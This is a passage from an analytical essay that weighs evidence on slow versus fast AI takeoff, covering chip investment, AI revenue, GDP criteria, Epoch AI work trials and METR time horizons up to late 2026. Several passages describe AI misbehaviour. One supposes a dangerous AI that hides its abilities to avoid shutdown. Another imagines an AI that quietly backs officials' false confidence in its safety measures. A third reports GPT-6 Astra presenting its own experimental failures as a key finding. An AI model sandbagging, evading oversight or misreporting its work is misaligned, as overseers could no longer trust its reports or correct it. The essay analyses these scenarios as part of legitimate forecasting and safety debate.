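The case for underinvestment is weak because it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that enough computing can automate any task and that software can replace all human labour without robots. With default settings, it projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that GATE and Davidson's model both base their estimates of the computing needed for human-level AI on comparisons with the brain, and nobody knows how reliable those comparisons are.

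GATE is also of little use for deciding between the two views of takeoff. In the model, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, so large effects arrive early. But a fast takeoff driven by software is practically impossible. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% in that year. GATE therefore can't represent the software explosion inside an otherwise ordinary economy that some people expect.

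In the GATE model, investors spend because of what they expect AI to do later, while in Christiano's argument they spend because weaker AI is already useful. Both reasons lead to heavy investment, but only the usefulness of weaker AI distinguishes slow takeoff from fast.

### The record up to December 2026

In his 2022 report, Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth". Data centers accounted for about 93% of it, or $108 billion. Four quarters of data center sales at that level would come to about $430 billion, more than 20 times the whole market of 2022. That is about 1.4% of American output or 0.4% of world output, though Nvidia sells to customers in many countries.

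Capital spending on AI is higher than this, since data centers also need buildings, electricity and other equipment, and some companies use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. But the physical growth is smaller than the growth in dollars suggests. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its quarterly revenue as profit, so much of what its customers pay reflects scarcity rather than the cost of making chips.

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. Davidson had said he would be surprised if the world's chip production doubled in less than 21 months, even with everyone trying hard to expand it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because he was estimating the quantity of all chips, and Nvidia can also increase its revenue by raising prices or taking factory space from other products. Still, money has moved into AI hardware at least as fast as he expected, and well before AI was worth trillions of dollars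 a year.

Training runs have grown too. Davidson put the largest publicly known run of mid-2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030 would pass 10²⁶, which is over 30 times the 2022 record. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's total computing nearly quadrupled each year up to 2025. The number of models also matters, because Christiano's argument about competition implies several projects of similar scale, which the basement scenario leaves out.

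Investors became much less confident in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a US stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...". Reuters, in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...".

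Nvidia reported its doubled revenue in the middle of this sell-off, so spending had not yet fallen along with share prices. The sell-off does suggest that much of the spending depends on expectations. Nvidia's profits show only that its customers are buying chips, not that they are earning the money back.

### How far the spending favours slow takeoff

The boom is stronger evidence against some fast-takeoff views than others. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with the slow-takeoff view would have given a 90% chance that AI chip sales would pass $400 billion a year before human-level AI. Someone who expected a basement project might have given it 10%, so the boom multiplies the odds of slow takeoff over that view by 9. Someone who expected a large industry but a late threshold might have given it 75%, in which case the boom multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A person who started at 50%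 on slow takeoff would end at 90% in the first comparison and about 55% in the second.

People who hold the late-threshold version of the fast-takeoff view can fairly say that they never denied there would be a boom. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that Yudkowsky had also predicted that AI was undervalued and would become more important. But this defence doesn't apply to what Yudkowsky expected in 2011.

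Revenue from AI is better evidence about takeoff speed than spending on compute. If a company pays for its chips with what its AI earns, then weaker AI is already useful. Spending funded by debt or advertising profits shows only that the company expects AI to be useful, and it might expect this just as strongly shortly before a fast takeoff.

The same hardware could also make the last stage more sudden, because the more computing it takes to train the first human-level AI, the more AI researchers its developers can run as soon as they have it. Davidson's best guess is that training would take 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 software, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁶ a second. Doing that training in four months would take chips that perform about 10²⁹ calculations a second, which is enough to run 10 trillion copies. If training needed only 10²⁸ calculations, the chips needed to finish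 it in four months could run only about 100,000 copies. Davidson expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than a year, mainly because of this abundance of AI labour, although a shortage of computing for experiments could slow it down.

Large investment would also let a breakthrough from outside current AI scale up faster. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn on a single consumer graphics card, the data centers that companies have built for language models could run a huge number of copies soon after someone found the method. The investment would then have made the decisive AI arrive more abruptly without having helped to produce it.

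Slow takeoff would have looked much less likely if AI had come close to fully automating AI research while the world still spent only a few tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, as it did in 2022. It would also have looked much less likely if a project with $100 million had overtaken rivals that had spent a thousand times as much, or if investors had ignored AI for years after it became able to do 6% of cognitive work, worth about $3 trillion a year. Such neglect by investors would have undermined the claim that useful systems attract capital, and it could have let one buyer make a sudden leap.

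The investment boom has already provided most of the evidence it can against the basement version of fast takeoff, unless the decisive AI is built without drawing on today's systems. No plausible amount of spending would on its own refute the version with a late threshold. Even 10% of world output, about $12 trillion a year, could be diverted from other investment with little change in total output, which is roughly how the build-up begins in GATE. Spending on that scale would count against the late-threshold version if it were funded by AI's own earnings, because AI would then be transforming the economy before it crossed the threshold.

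The most relevant measure for a takeoff caused by a sudden purchase of chips is the share of the world's AI computing that goes into the largest training run. One buyer could raise that share 100-fold from 0.1% before reaching Davidson's limit of 10%, but could only double it from 5%.

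## Economic output and revenue before full automation

Revenue and output measure what people already get from AI, unlike spending on chips, which reflects what companies expect from it. The best-known proposed sign of a slow takeoff is Christiano's criterion that world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Nobody can check this until output is already growing very fast, but AI revenue rises sooner. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion, while the world economy still looked fairly ordinary.

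### Whether past growth ever broke the criterion

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked the criterion against history by looking for times when world output doubled in n years without ever having doubled in 4n years before. There appear to be two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the time farming began, with no sign of a doubling in any earlier period of 24,000 years.

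Both cases depend on very sparse estimates. For the older one, AI Impacts inferred that output had been growing slowly enough to take about 45,000 years to double. A note from May 2020 also marks the study's spreadsheet as temporarily wrong. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, and Astral Codex Ten points out that British output looks like a smooth curve through it. A fast takeoff would therefore have a weakly supported precedent, and anyone who thinks AI will resemble industry more than farming has some reason to expect the criterion to hold.

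### How a smooth rise can count as fast

The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the criterion can misclassify a gradual takeoff. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates, even if its own growth never jumps.

Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and human output also grew a little, so the economy slightly more than doubled, which narrowly meets the criterion.

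His example extends to other growth rates. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output *A* grows by a factor *g* each year. Total output doubles over the next year when 1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), so the first one-year doubling starts when *A* = 1/(*g* − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was *A*/*g*⁴. Total output has doubled over those four years only if 1 + *A* is at least 2(1 + *A*/*g*⁴), which simplifies to *g*⁴(3 − *g*) ≥ 2. This holds for growth factors up to about 2.97. At a factor of 2 or less, the economy never doubles in a single year, because total output grows more slowly than AI output.

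| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth of total output in each of the four years before | Growth over those four years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 185% | slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 98% | fast, narrowly |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 50% | fast |

AI output grows smoothly in every row. In the last row, the economy passes through 9% and 33% growth before reaching 100%, much as Christiano's argument about successive AIs implies, but the takeoff still counts as fast under the criterion. The threefold case misses counting as slow by two percentage points. If human output grows by 3% a year instead of staying flat, the limit rises to about 3.2 and the same case counts as slow.

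AI companies have been growing faster than this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The 2024 rate is right at the limit. If AI kept growing at either of the later rates until it was about as large as the rest of the economy, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's criterion, however smooth the growth was.

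Christiano gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than his simple model predicts. People and AIs produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, so AI adds to output earlier. Chips and factories multiply more slowly than AI workers do, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research. Part of AI's current growth also comes from rising investment, which gets harder to increase once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. One reader disagreed with the first reason because he thought people would add a negligible amount to what AI can do alone. He said he would think a slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind about this.

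Christiano also saw a reason to expect a faster takeoff. AI systems may work mainly on AI research, a field with few human workers. Progress could then speed up once AI did as much work as millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Whether takeoff counts as slow or fast might even depend on how accountants value research that AI companies do for themselves and never sell.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his criterion at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay. Nearly all of that probability was for takeoffs that would only narrowly count as fast. He gave less than 10% to the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky's side describes. A takeoff could therefore count as fast by Christiano's criterion even if he was right about most of what he and Yudkowsky disagree on. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more confident that takeoff would be slow by this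 criterion, giving it a 69% chance when Astral Codex Ten wrote about the debate.

### Losing control before output moves

Kokotajlo, who was also the contact author for the AI Impacts study, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that people preparing for AI should care most about the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks. The AI abilities that would bring about that point may differ from those that would speed up the economy, and the delays before each effect would differ too. Unless someone can show that the abilities and delays closely match, the two events could come years apart, in either order.

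He describes several ways in which people could lose control first. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run can't replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the whole economy takes years because it means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, while Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. And an AI with harmful goals wouldn't need an army to begin with, because it might only have to support the people who were already assuring officials that its safety measures worked.

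Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, but it shows that the balance of power can shift permanently while total output stays on trend.

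He would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. People would have seen smaller AI failures and learned from them, many would be alarmed, several projects would be near the front, and the world would already be strange. A takeoff can be slow by these conditions but fast by the criterion, or the reverse. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI is so profitable that everyone is paying attention, but it takes years to spread, and the takeoff is fast by the criterion because growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a government commandeers the country's computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents while it is still too expensive to change the economy. This takeoff is slow by the criterion because output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

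Christiano wasn't convinced, according to Kokotajlo's account of a conversation between them. He still expected output to accelerate first, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than past products and could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his position. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong one against using GDP as a warning sign, but it is weaker as a case for fast takeoff, because some of his scenarios include enormous profits from less capable AI, the kind of early impact Christiano predicts.

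### Short timelines

Kokotajlo later gave a simpler reason to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems don't have enough time to spread through the economy and double it.

If the first one-year doubling of output starts in January 2029, a four-year doubling before it would have to run from 2025 through 2028. If output grew by its usual 3% or so in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double in time. If the one-year doubling starts in January 2031 instead, growth of 19% a year from 2027 through 2030 would be enough.

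Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect something close to the first schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation of AI research in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts don't settle the matter, because doubling world output with such AI could still take years of building robots and factories, and output could grow by 20% or 30% a year in the meantime.

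Christiano more or less accepted the conditional. He said people find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly because they have trouble imagining transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s, and he thought the 2030s most likely. If he is right, part of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about when transformative AI will arrive. Evidence that human-level AI is closer makes the criterion harder to meet, even if it gives no sign of a jump.

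### Regulation, slow adoption and hidden ability

Yudkowsky expects little economic impact early on, even if capable AI exists for some time. In his view, a technology can work for years and add almost nothing to GDP while it waits for government approval. Astral Codex Ten reports that he has said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, since governments can delay the cars indefinitely but AI could cause a catastrophe without their approval.

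He also thinks that a dangerous AI might hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and would need to reach 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If people would shut it down if they knew how close it was, its best strategy would be to seem less intelligent for the year it takes to reach 800. During that year, output would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allowed.

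Christiano first gave his usual answer about testing, that he would forecast which jobs AI does and how much people pay for it, but Yudkowsky seemed to have no view on either. That would make Yudkowsky's position hard to test, but not necessarily false. In his reply to the blog post, Christiano argued more directly that anyone could list uses for AI short of superintelligence worth trillions of dollars in total, and that five to ten more years of growth at current rates would reach that amount.

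The argument from regulation also applies to some uses of AI more than others. A car or a drug needs a licence, but a company can start using AI to write software or answer customers without anyone's approval. Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who find work right away, suggests that slow adoption wouldn't hold back an AI that could do whole jobs. The growth in AI revenue since 2021 counts against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which rules and habits keep people from buying AI at all. It doesn't count against his narrower claim that total world output will stay near its trend until very late.

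### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025 (Blake 2026, *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*). The $80.7 billion loss is weak evidence about whether the product is useful, because $72.4 billion of it came from accounting adjustments that involved no cash.

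Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Because the loss was only about 3% of revenue, customers were paying for nearly all of the company's operating costs, including computing. That is better evidence of usefulness than growth funded by investors. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says the company expects $451.6 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to afford them.

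The $81 billion is a *run rate*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's is lower, and the company told investors that it was almost $50 billion for September, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, compares this with the higher figures reported earlier. An error that large in such a closely watched number is a good reason not to read much into any single revenue figure.

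Together the two companies make about $131 billion a year. Under the assumptions of Christiano's 2023 revenue argument, this much revenue favours slow takeoff by a factor of about 3.

Anthropic's growth may have slowed since the spring. In the first quarter of 2026, it grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold, which Todd thought the world didn't have enough computing to sustain. He asked whether the company would stay on its longer trend of about tenfold a year or fall back toward OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, centered on mid-August. A rise from there to $81 billion by the end of October implies annual growth of only two- to threefold. This estimate is rough because it compares two slightly different measures over a couple of months. Growth at that rate would be near or below the limit at which a smooth rise stops counting as slow,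 whereas growth in early 2026 was far above it.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more from it, and competition from free models is likely to keep prices below what the AI is worth to them. Kokotajlo also uses revenue, despite his objections to GDP. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it as one of three ways to forecast when AI will fully automate coding, alongside the length of tasks that AI can complete and the speedup it gives programmers. To their surprise, all three gave similar dates. If revenue and ability do move together, practical obstacles are not preventing much of what current systems can do from showing up in revenue.

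### Output, productivity and jobs

Revenue of $131 billion is only about 0.4% of American output and 0.1% of world output. Even if all of it were new American output that appeared within a year, it would raise growth by 0.4 percentage points, and ordinary swings in growth are often larger. The real contribution could be smaller, because many customers are abroad and because national accounts treat AI that a business buys as an input to what the business sells. It could also be larger, if customers gain much more than they pay. Economists can't yet detect an effect of this size in statistics on growth or productivity (output per hour of work).

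In the growth-factor illustration, an AI sector worth 0.1% of world output would add about 0.15 percentage points to growth over the next year if it grew 2.5-fold, 0.2 points if it tripled and 0.3 points if it quadrupled. Growing 2.5-fold leads in about eight years to a takeoff that counts as slow, and quadrupling leads in about four years to one that counts as fast, but nobody could tell the two cases apart from today's GDP.

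Employment figures show effects in particular occupations. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs". Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one American job in 800, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". Building data centers created jobs over the same period, and Goldman estimates that related construction employment is 319,000 jobs above trend.

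Call centers are a clearer case. Revelio Labs reported in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" that worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincides with the spread of AI chatbots, but it is small for work that we might expect language models to do well.

Layoff counts can overstate or understate how many people AI has replaced. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a company that stops hiring because of AI doesn't appear in the count. But if AI were already replacing people on the scale that a four-year doubling of economic output requires, it would be obvious without these counts.

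### Benchmark scores and usable work

AI's modest effect on output is surprising given its test scores. Epoch AI has tried to find out why by giving models the same work as its own staff, from designing charts to planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round from October in which the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A model would have to meet all of a task's requirements before Epoch AI could hand the task over.

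The missing 35% matters more than it sounds because somebody would still have to check each piece of work and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Both models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

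*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer models again fell short on every task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

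Their predecessors also had similar scores on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, and both models scored 65% on Epoch AI's work. Models with similar index scores therefore had equal results in October but differed by 17 points in November. The index is evidently a loose guide to how much of an organization's work a model can do, at least for an organization like Epoch AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them directly.

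Steady progress in a model's quality could have a sudden effect on its use. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 independent requirements before anyone will accept it. A model that meets each one 90% of the time produces acceptable work on 12% of its attempts. This rises to 36% if it meets each one 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern fits Epoch AI's experience with simple charts. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work.

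Paid freelance work shows the same thing on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. Even after this sixfold rise, AI still fell short of the standard on about 84% of projects.

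Both sides can find support in this evidence. A model that meets 82% of the requirements without finishing a single task fits Yudkowsky's view of precursors very well. But people evidently pay a great deal for AI work they have to correct, since Anthropic has $17 billion in quarterly revenue, and that fits Christiano's view.

### Large revenue with output still on trend

The investment boom is evidence against the small-team version of fast takeoff. Revenue of this size adds little to that evidence, because revenue and investment are too closely linked to count separately. The revenue is again almost no evidence against Yudkowsky's later version, which predicts little beyond a ceiling on world economic growth.

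Christiano's view depends less on current AI revenue than on how high revenue gets before AI becomes transformative. In his reply to the blog post, he wrote that a slow takeoff by his criterion is very likely if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars by then. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought whether takeoff is slow would depend on how people value speculative investments in AI. Revenue is now within that lower range and would have to grow about 76-fold to reach even $10 trillion. That would take until late 2030 if revenue triples every year, until about August 2029 at the 4.7-fold annual rate of 2025, and until late 2028 at the eightfold annual rate of early 2026.

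How strongly an ordinary economy in December 2026 favors fast takeoff therefore depends on how far away human-level AI is. If it is ten years away, people with either view would have expected roughly what has happened, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it is one year away, the slow-takeoff view implied much larger effects by now. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of output staying this close to its trend was 10% under the slow-takeoff view and 80% under the late-threshold view. The odds would then move toward fast takeoff by a factor of 8.

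People who accept the AI Futures Project's dates should also accept most of that shift, unless they expect a long delay between human-level AI and its effects on output. People who are confident of a slow takeoff can instead conclude from the same figures that human-level AI will arrive after 2027. GDP and revenue can't be used to decide which group is right, because they contain very little information about how close AI is to doing everything people can do.

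## Capability jumps between model generations

Tests of AI models indicate how close AI is to human level more directly than GDP does. Companies release new models every few months, so there are many chances to see whether ability rises in small steps or in leaps.

Christiano expects few leaps between model generations because he thinks measurable trends seldom break. Yudkowsky thinks these trends may hold or break. His view doesn't depend on a break, since an improvement of ordinary size could carry AI past a critical threshold. A leap would therefore be some evidence against Christiano's view, but a long run of smooth releases would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

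Whether a new model counts as a jump also depends on how ability is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that judging the size of an improvement requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of progress, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI ability has this property.

### GPT-3 and the smooth line

In 2021 the argument about measures centered on GPT-3. Language models learn to predict text, and researchers often report their prediction error as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the previous best model had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 reached 20.5. One participant thought this put GPT-3 perhaps two years ahead of schedule, which is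 a modest jump. But GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining, and that surprised many people.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that perplexity had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. He challenged anyone to produce a forecast from 2018 of how large a model would have to be before it could learn from examples in a prompt, and asked which ability would come next and at what size. Yudkowsky agreed and compared perplexity to brain size. Someone could plot the growth of our ancestors' brains over a million years as a smooth line, but couldn't use it to predict when humans would land on the Moon. They might be able to if they had already watched the same history on a few other planets and knew where on the line such events fell. Another participant applied this to safety, arguing that if nobody could tell from falling perplexity when models would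 be able to write a simple video game, nobody can tell from it when a model will be able to escape human control.

Christiano replied, as he usually did, that he could also forecast task scores, the jobs AI does and what people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky could name other measures. Another participant expected most task scores to change fairly smoothly with perplexity and thought exceptions, possibly including arithmetic, would be harder to find.

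OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives each side some support. OpenAI had accurately forecast how many problems in a programming set GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. But it found some abilities hard to forecast. In one test, a model must judge whether a bet was wise, given its odds, when the bet happened to turn out badly. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

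Revenue is an even less reliable guide to a new ability. As someone pointed out in the 2021 discussion, a new kind of model earns nothing until the first version that people will pay for, so revenue before then doesn't show when that version will arrive. Christiano's measures work best for things AI can already do a little.

### Emergent abilities and strict scoring

Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic was a leading example. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest version, with 13 billion, got less than 10%.

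Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that strict scoring creates many of these jumps. For example, a model that gets two digits of a sum right and one wrong receives no credit. When they counted the wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced emergent abilities in image-recognition networks by scoring them more strictly.

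For example, if a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in about 0.003% of attempts. At 99% per step, a model completes it in 37% of attempts. The table shows a series of imaginary models, each of which makes half as many errors as the one before.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
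|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 221 steps |

With each model, the error rate per step halves and the length of task it can complete doubles. Despite this steady improvement, success on the 100-step task looks like a breakthrough halfway down the table. Researchers who tested only that task would need about 38,000 attempts to see the first model succeed once, but if they measured errors per step, they could forecast every model's success rate on it.

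The breakthrough is still real for anyone who needs the 100-step task done, because only the last two models are useful to them. The forecast also requires knowing how many steps the task has. The last model in the table would succeed 73% of the time if an attack on a power grid takes 100 steps, but only 4% of the time if it takes 1,000. Nobody knows the equivalent number for the abilities Yudkowsky worries about, so his objection still stands even if strict scoring causes all the jumps in test scores.

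In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found another obstacle to forecasting. A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer as well as the right one, and those probabilities are harder to predict from smaller models.

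Some warning is possible, though. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. They used this to forecast when the ability would appear without the extra training, in models trained with up to four times as much computation. At the rate OpenAI's computing grew up to 2025, a fourfold increase corresponds to about a year's notice.

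### How often technologies jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends and in 2020 reported ten events that had clearly put some measure at least 100 years ahead of its previous trend, plus 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but probably brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts chose trends where people suspected a jump, so jumps should be rarer in technology in general.

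This base rate is hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold improvement, which no single model is likely to bring. A one-year jump would be an eightfold improvement all at once, but it would have been too small for the survey to include.

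### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress between generations is METR's *time horizon*, which Tadepalli used in his model. An AI's time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. It resembles the last column of the table above, but measures human working time instead of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

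METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

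Growth in time horizons has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before. It forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

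Progress can speed up without a jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that a jump would come in 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. With such a jump, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over a quarter of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

A better candidate for a jump appeared in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. With a doubling time of four months, it would have been just under eight. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her January forecast of about 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year already looked much too low by March. But she didn't take the 12 hours literally, because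 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks couldn't show whether Opus 4.6's time horizon was barely longer than its predecessor's or 13 times as long.

The problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the others. An AI that succeeds at nearly every task could have a time horizon of almost any length above that of the longest tasks. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

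The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

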